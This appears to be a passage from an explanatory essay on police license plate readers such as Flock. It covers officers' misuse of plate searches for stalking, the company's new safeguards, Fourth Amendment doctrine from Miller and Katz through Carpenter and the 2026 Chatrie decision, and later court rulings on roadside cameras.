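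In the memo, the official looks up Mary Smith's other visitors out of curiosity. The *Washington Post* investigation found at least 50 real officers who had been accused of or charged with using plate readers for unauthorized purposes, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new boyfriends, or women they wanted to meet.

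Marci Bakely, who lives in Georgia, could not understand how her former boyfriend, a police chief in a nearby town, always knew where she had been. She searched her home for hidden cameras and had a mechanic check her car for trackers. He eventually told her he had used Flock and said he wouldn't look again. Months later she checked a website that collects police search logs and found that he had searched for her car hundreds of times over about 13 months. The total was roughly 600 including searches for her teenage daughter's car. Police arrested him in November 2025 on charges that included stalking, and he died before trial.

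Other cases have had different outcomes. A California jury convicted a former deputy of stalking his former fiancée and of unauthorized access to data, among other charges, and he received six years in prison. A Wisconsin officer has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office. Investigators allege that he used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. According to the complaint, he labeled his searches as "welfare" checks. In Idaho, the attorney general did not charge a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, and said that misusing a plate reader was not in itself a crime under state law.

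Flock says such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 known cases would be about one in 3,000. But that figure includes only people who were caught, and Bakely's former boyfriend ran the department that should have caught him. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job over 192 improper searches, said "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His chief said an audit had found only one offender.

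### Evidence that the cameras help

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, accepts that some misuse is inevitable. He argues that search logs help catch people who misuse the system, and that the benefits outweigh the harm because Flock helped with more than a million criminal investigations in a year. That number comes from the company, and "helped" could mean anything from solving a murder to running one search that led nowhere.

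Roebuck (2026) reported in *From missing children to homicide suspects* that Flock has also put more than 3,000 solved cases on a searchable map. They include recovered cars, missing people and murder suspects. Some are persuasive, because it's fairly easy to see how a camera helps when it picks up an abductor's car. But a collection of successes can't show how many of the cases police would have solved anyway, or whether car theft has fallen. Researchers would need to compare similar places with and without the cameras to find out.

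Most of these examples also begin with a known crime or a missing person. They are good evidence for letting police look up a particular car, and much weaker evidence for searching everybody's movements for suspicious patterns.

Success can also be hard to judge. Police used Flock cameras to track and arrest a former North Carolina officer who, authorities said, had threatened to open fire on the crowd at a Louisiana festival. A grand jury later chose not to charge him, and state authorities said his family had taken him to a treatment facility. The cameras may have prevented a massacre, but it's also possible that he would never have carried out the threat.

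### Flock's new rules

On August 13, 2026, after the *Post* investigation, Flock announced that it would make several optional safeguards mandatory by January 1. Officers will have to enter a code linking each search to a case, and the company will flag emergency exceptions for review. Every department will also have to run a tool that looks for abnormal searches and locks the user out until an internal review. The optional version of this tool had recently exposed misuse in Savannah, Georgia, where the police department fired six employees.

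Flock also cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, though departments can keep records longer as evidence in a case. A city can now limit outside agencies' searches of its data to certain types of offense, which lets it block immigration searches.

Rankin and Lauer reported some skeptical reactions. The ACLU said the shorter retention period could be "a step in the right direction" but saw little new in the rest. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates over plate readers, called the changes "window dressing," because police would still decide whom to search for without asking a judge. Chuck Wexler, who heads a policing think tank, thought police departments' own policies were more likely than the company's changes to balance privacy and crime-fighting.

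With the shorter retention period of seven days, the official could not have drawn Jack's two-year heat map or noticed his six-week absence from Maple Road. The shorter period would do less to limit the pattern searches in OS Investigate, since the prompt about visits to three shops needs only three days of data.

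## Stanley's legal argument and the courts

In "Meet Jack," Stanley doesn't discuss whether the official is breaking the law. He makes his legal argument in *The Crisis in Fourth Amendment Jurisprudence* (2010), a paper for the American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group. Police usually need a warrant for a search, but Stanley thought the Supreme Court defined "search" far too narrowly because of the third-party doctrine and a test based on people's expectations of privacy. In a blog post about the paper, *Reviving the Fourth Amendment and American Privacy* (2010), he wrote that this problem had hung over all the privacy battles of his nine years at the ACLU.

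### Records that someone else holds

The third-party doctrine comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's canceled checks and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment right in them, because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man had dialed on his landline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine*, the doctrine meant that the Fourth Amendment did not protect records of the websites people visit, the people they email, or their utilities and education.

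Stanley found the results arbitrary. The Fourth Amendment covers what people say on the phone and write in sealed letters, although other companies carry both, but it doesn't cover the numbers they dial. He also borrowed the legal scholar Daniel Solove's point that the doctrine treats the government like anybody else. A customer who lets a bank clerk see her checks hasn't agreed to show them to the police. She also has little choice about showing them to the clerk, as Justice William Brennan pointed out in his *Miller* dissent, because nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account.

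His objection about scale matters most for someone like Jack. In *Miller* and *Smith*, the police were after one person they already suspected. Stanley called this "retail" surveillance and contrasted it with the "wholesale" kind, in which a government collects everyone's records and looks through them for wrongdoing. His main example was a unit of the US Treasury that gathers reports of large or suspicious transactions from across the country and mines them for signs of crime. The justices of the 1970s had not had to consider anything like that, but their rule allowed it.

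### A test based on expectations

The other rule comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Court held that the Fourth Amendment protected a man's calls from a phone booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed a two-part test, which later courts adopted. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable.

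Stanley called the expectation-of-privacy test circular. If the government watches people closely enough, a realistic person stops expecting privacy and so loses the right to it. In theory, the FBI could announce a new surveillance technique in Super Bowl ads and destroy any expectation that it wouldn't be used. He suggested asking whether people *desire* privacy, or intend to preserve it, instead of whether they expect it.

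That would fix only the first half of the test. Judges would still have to decide which desires are reasonable, and Stanley wanted them to rely on the culture's long-standing sense of what is private. The Court had already acknowledged the problem in *Smith*. It wrote in a footnote that if the government announced on television that it would enter all homes without warrants, judges would have to ask what privacy people *ought* to have. This approach handles the Super Bowl ads fairly well but helps less with cameras that spread slowly over twenty years, because there is no single announcement for a judge to disregard.

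Stanley also thought the courts were wrong about what people expect, because most people believe that their bank, doctor and internet provider will keep their information private.

### Why he expected reform

"Meet Jack" is more hopeful than its title suggests, and Stanley's first reason was the history of free speech. In March 1919, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote three unanimous Supreme Court decisions against socialists who had spoken out against the First World War. Eight months later he and Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in a similar case, and in 1931 the Court struck down a state law for violating the First Amendment. Stanley thought technology might lead the courts to protect privacy, as the war had led them to protect speech.

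He also pointed to strong dissents in the privacy cases, and to conservative judges who might join liberal ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, had written the 2001 decision that police need a warrant to scan a house with a thermal imager. State law was a fourth source of change. An ACLU review found that 11 states had rejected the third-party doctrine to some extent under their own law, and nine more had indicated that they might. Another 12 departed from it in minor ways, and 18 followed the federal rule.

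### The mosaic theory

Stanley doesn't use the word "mosaic" in the paper. He does quote Brennan's remark that a person's bank records add up to "a virtual current biography," which is much the same idea. The word became prominent in location cases that August, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a suspect whose car police had tracked by GPS for four weeks. As an argument, the theory runs roughly like this:

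1. Following someone everywhere for weeks used to be so difficult that people could reasonably expect nobody to do it.
2. A record of all those movements reveals things that no single sighting does.
3. Collecting the whole record therefore invades a privacy that each sighting leaves intact.
4. So the collection can be a search even if no single sighting is.

*United States v. Knotts* (1983) was an obstacle to this argument. Police had used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements. This raises the question of how a thousand sightings could be a search if one isn't. The first premise is meant to answer it by treating the old difficulty of surveillance as a protection that people had relied on. The Court also left room for the argument by saying that different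 principles might apply if police ever adopted "dragnet type" practices.

The GPS case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). The Court ruled on property grounds, because the police had physically attached a device to the car. But five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought the prolonged tracking invaded the driver's privacy.

The Supreme Court made that view a holding in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of Radio Shack robberies had obtained a suspect's cell-site records without a warrant, and the Court held that getting seven days of them was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more than checks or dialed numbers, and because nobody really "shares" records that a phone produces simply by being on. The Court left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not decide whether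 police could obtain less than a week's records without a warrant.

### Kerr's objections

Orin Kerr, a law professor, had urged courts to reject the mosaic theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Judges had traditionally asked whether each step the police took was a search. Under the mosaic theory they have to consider the steps together, and Kerr doubted that they could do so consistently. They would have to decide how many days of monitoring amount to a search, whether plate or credit card records count or only GPS, and whether following a man for a week, stopping for a month and then pulling his phone records is one search or none. Officers need these answers before they start, but under the theory they get them only afterward. Kerr thought legislatures were better placed to write such rules.

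He had also defended the third-party doctrine in *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009). A criminal who once had to walk across town, where police could see him, to meet an accomplice can now telephone instead. If the phone company's records were off limits, the technology would hide a part of the crime that used to happen in the open. He argued that the doctrine restores the old balance and gives police a clear rule, because an officer only needs to know who holds a record, not how it got there.

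The first of these arguments is good for dialed numbers but much weaker for location. Carrying a phone doesn't make a robber harder to see. The phone creates a trail that police in 1970 never had, so requiring a warrant for it takes away nothing they used to have. Kerr's point about clarity is harder to answer, and the Court made its own attempt in 2026.

### Two hours of a phone's location

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but witness accounts and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone beforehand. The police got a geofence warrant, which makes a company disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

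The warrant worked in three stages. Google first supplied location records, without names, for the 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, both within and beyond the 150 meters. The police then chose three and got their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area immediately afterward.

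On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining Chatrie's location records from Google was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared Google's records with the phone company's records in *Carpenter* and found Google's more revealing on every measure. The phone company had logged Carpenter's position an average of 101 times a day, while Google logged a user's position about 720 times a day. Google's users also consulted their own records, to remember a restaurant or a walk, so the records resembled a private journal.

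The government's main argument was that two hours is too short to reveal much. At 720 points a day, two hours comes to only 60 points, fewer than Carpenter's phone had produced in a single day. Kagan gave several answers:

- One trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer is private, and police with this database can choose to look at exactly that trip.
- The Fourth Amendment has never had a minimum quantity. The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes.
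- A grace period would raise endless questions. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for the morning, wait half an hour, and then ask for the afternoon?
- The government conceded that following someone into a home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Police can't know that before they look.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Google's location service, unlike cell-site records, was optional and that only about a third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google had prompted people repeatedly, sometimes warning that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise, without explaining how closely it would track them. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires agreeing to something, so if each agreement gave up their rights, the protection in *Carpenter* would cover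 almost nothing they do on one.

### How the justices divided

Six justices supported the judgment, and Kagan wrote the opinion for a majority of five. That majority included two conservatives, John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, so Stanley's hope for a coalition was reasonable. Clarence Thomas, whom Stanley had named as a possible ally, dissented.

Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote for different reasons. He would drop the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text, and ask whether the police searched a person's "papers" or "effects." Google's agreement called the location records the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete them. Gorsuch concluded that they were his property even though Google stored them, just as a driver still owns the keys he hands to a valet. He repeated one of Stanley's complaints almost exactly, asking whether anyone seriously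 believes that Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks and doctors. His approach would probably give less protection to a driver photographed by a police camera, because he can't edit or delete the picture of his car.

In his dissent, Samuel Alito criticized the Court for hearing the case. Lower courts had found that the police relied on the warrant in good faith, so Chatrie would probably stay convicted whatever the Court decided. Google had also moved these records onto users' devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, Alito thought that two hours of records centered on a bank, from a service Chatrie had chosen to use, fell well short of the records protected in *Carpenter*. Amy Coney Barrett joined most of that analysis. In her own short dissent, she accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in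 public movements he had voluntarily disclosed.

Alito's best question was why bank records should get less protection than phone location records. Card payments can show which clinic someone visited and which church they give to, and living without a bank card is about as hard as living without a phone. Yet *Miller* still allows police to get bank records without a warrant. Stanley would agree that the distinction makes little sense, but he would resolve it by overruling *Miller*, which the majority left in place.

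### From the records taken to the records available

Since *Jones*, the amount of tracking in the main cases has fallen sharply:

| Case | What police used | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | A beeper in a car they were following | Hours | No |
| *Jones* (2012) | A GPS device on a car | 28 days | Yes, on property grounds, though five justices also cited privacy |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell-site records | 7 days | Yes |
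| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's location records | 2 hours | Yes |

The decision in the last row is odd under a strict mosaic theory, because two hours of location records show only a small part of a person's movements. The majority still considered those movements as a whole, but it did so by looking at all the records in the database the police could draw from. Kagan wrote that because Google held records of nearly all of a user's movements, the government had "a virtual panopticon," and that choosing a few useful hours with hindsight made the intrusion no smaller.

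This settles some of Kerr's questions, at least for phones. He had used them to argue that neither long nor short surveillance should count as a search. The Court agreed that the line between the two was unworkable, but it treated both as searches. In Jack's case, the official would now need a warrant, or an emergency, to get a phone company's records for even the one night Jack spent near Mr. Narushima. But the reasoning raises a new question about how complete a database has to be before a small extract from it counts as a search.

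The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the Midlothian warrant was valid. That court must consider whether police had probable cause at each stage and whether the warrant described the search precisely enough. Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third stages failed, because the officers chose whom to look at more closely without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

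### Buying the same records

The Court also did not discuss agencies that buy phone locations from data brokers, as several do. Its wording can support either side on whether such a purchase is a search. Kagan wrote at one point that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the records, and an agency that buys them makes no demand. But she wrote elsewhere that a search occurs when the government "accesses" them, which an agency clearly does when it buys them.

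The argument for letting police buy location records is that the seller is willing and police get only what an advertiser could, while the argument against is that the phone owner's privacy is equally at stake whether police pay for the records or serve an order.

The second argument fits the majority's reasoning better, because Kagan based the expectation of privacy on the records themselves, not on how police got them. She also wrote that ordinary phone use doesn't leave private information free to be "passed on to the government." But Chatrie's records came from an order to Google, and a lower court could limit the ruling to such orders. Brokers' records usually lack names, but that may not help the government much, because the first two batches of records from Google lacked them too.

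### Cameras on public roads

License plate readers raise a different problem because drivers don't give the record to a third party. A court could abandon *Miller* and still hold, following *Knotts*, that anyone may watch a car on a public road.

Most courts have taken that view. *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* (Techdirt, 2024) describes a case from that year in which Flock's cameras had photographed a suspect's car three times in 30 days. The judge thought this far too little to reveal all his movements. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" but found that plate records differed too much from cell-site records. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a federal judge in Virginia wrote that courts had "almost uniformly" reached the same result. He ruled for the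 city because its cameras record cars only at fixed points on public roads.

A federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, broke with this pattern on October 1, 2026. A Tulsa County deputy had looked up a car with California plates in Flock's database and found 50 sightings in several states over about a month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Hill ruled that the database search required a warrant and excluded the drugs from evidence, according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*.

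Accounts differ on what prompted the deputy's search. Smalley reports that the deputy had seen the car change lanes without signaling. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he typed "traffic violation" as his reason before seeing one.

Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*. She accepted that plate readers provide less detailed data than phones, but objected that they record every passing car and let police look back over an extended period whenever they like. She answered the argument about public roads by saying that phones travel in public too. That reply is probably the weakest step in her reasoning, because Kagan had distinguished *Knotts* partly because phones also follow people into private places. *Jones* is more helpful to drivers, since the five justices who cited privacy there were discussing a car on public roads.

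The numbers also raise Kerr's question again. Three sightings in a month were not a search, but 50 were, even though 50 is fewer than two a day. A court could avoid choosing a number by applying *Chatrie*'s rule that quantity doesn't matter, but that rule rested on a nearly complete database. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie decision actually means for ALPR technology* argues that the company's cameras capture only "discrete observations." That argument weakens as Flock installs more cameras, so a lookup that needs no warrant today might need one in a few years, even if officers do nothing differently.

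The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a suit claiming that San Jose's plate readers violate the state constitution. Stanley had ranked California first among the states that reject the third-party doctrine, so the result suggests that his state-by-state approach may achieve little against cameras.

Observers disagree about the trend. In October, Reason wrote that the San Jose result was much more typical than Hill's. By November 10, Tokson (2026) wrote in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases indicated the cameras were unconstitutional. Hill's decision doesn't bind other judges, and as of October 7 the Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal. The Norfolk plaintiffs have appealed their loss, so a higher court may decide how *Chatrie* applies to roadside cameras.
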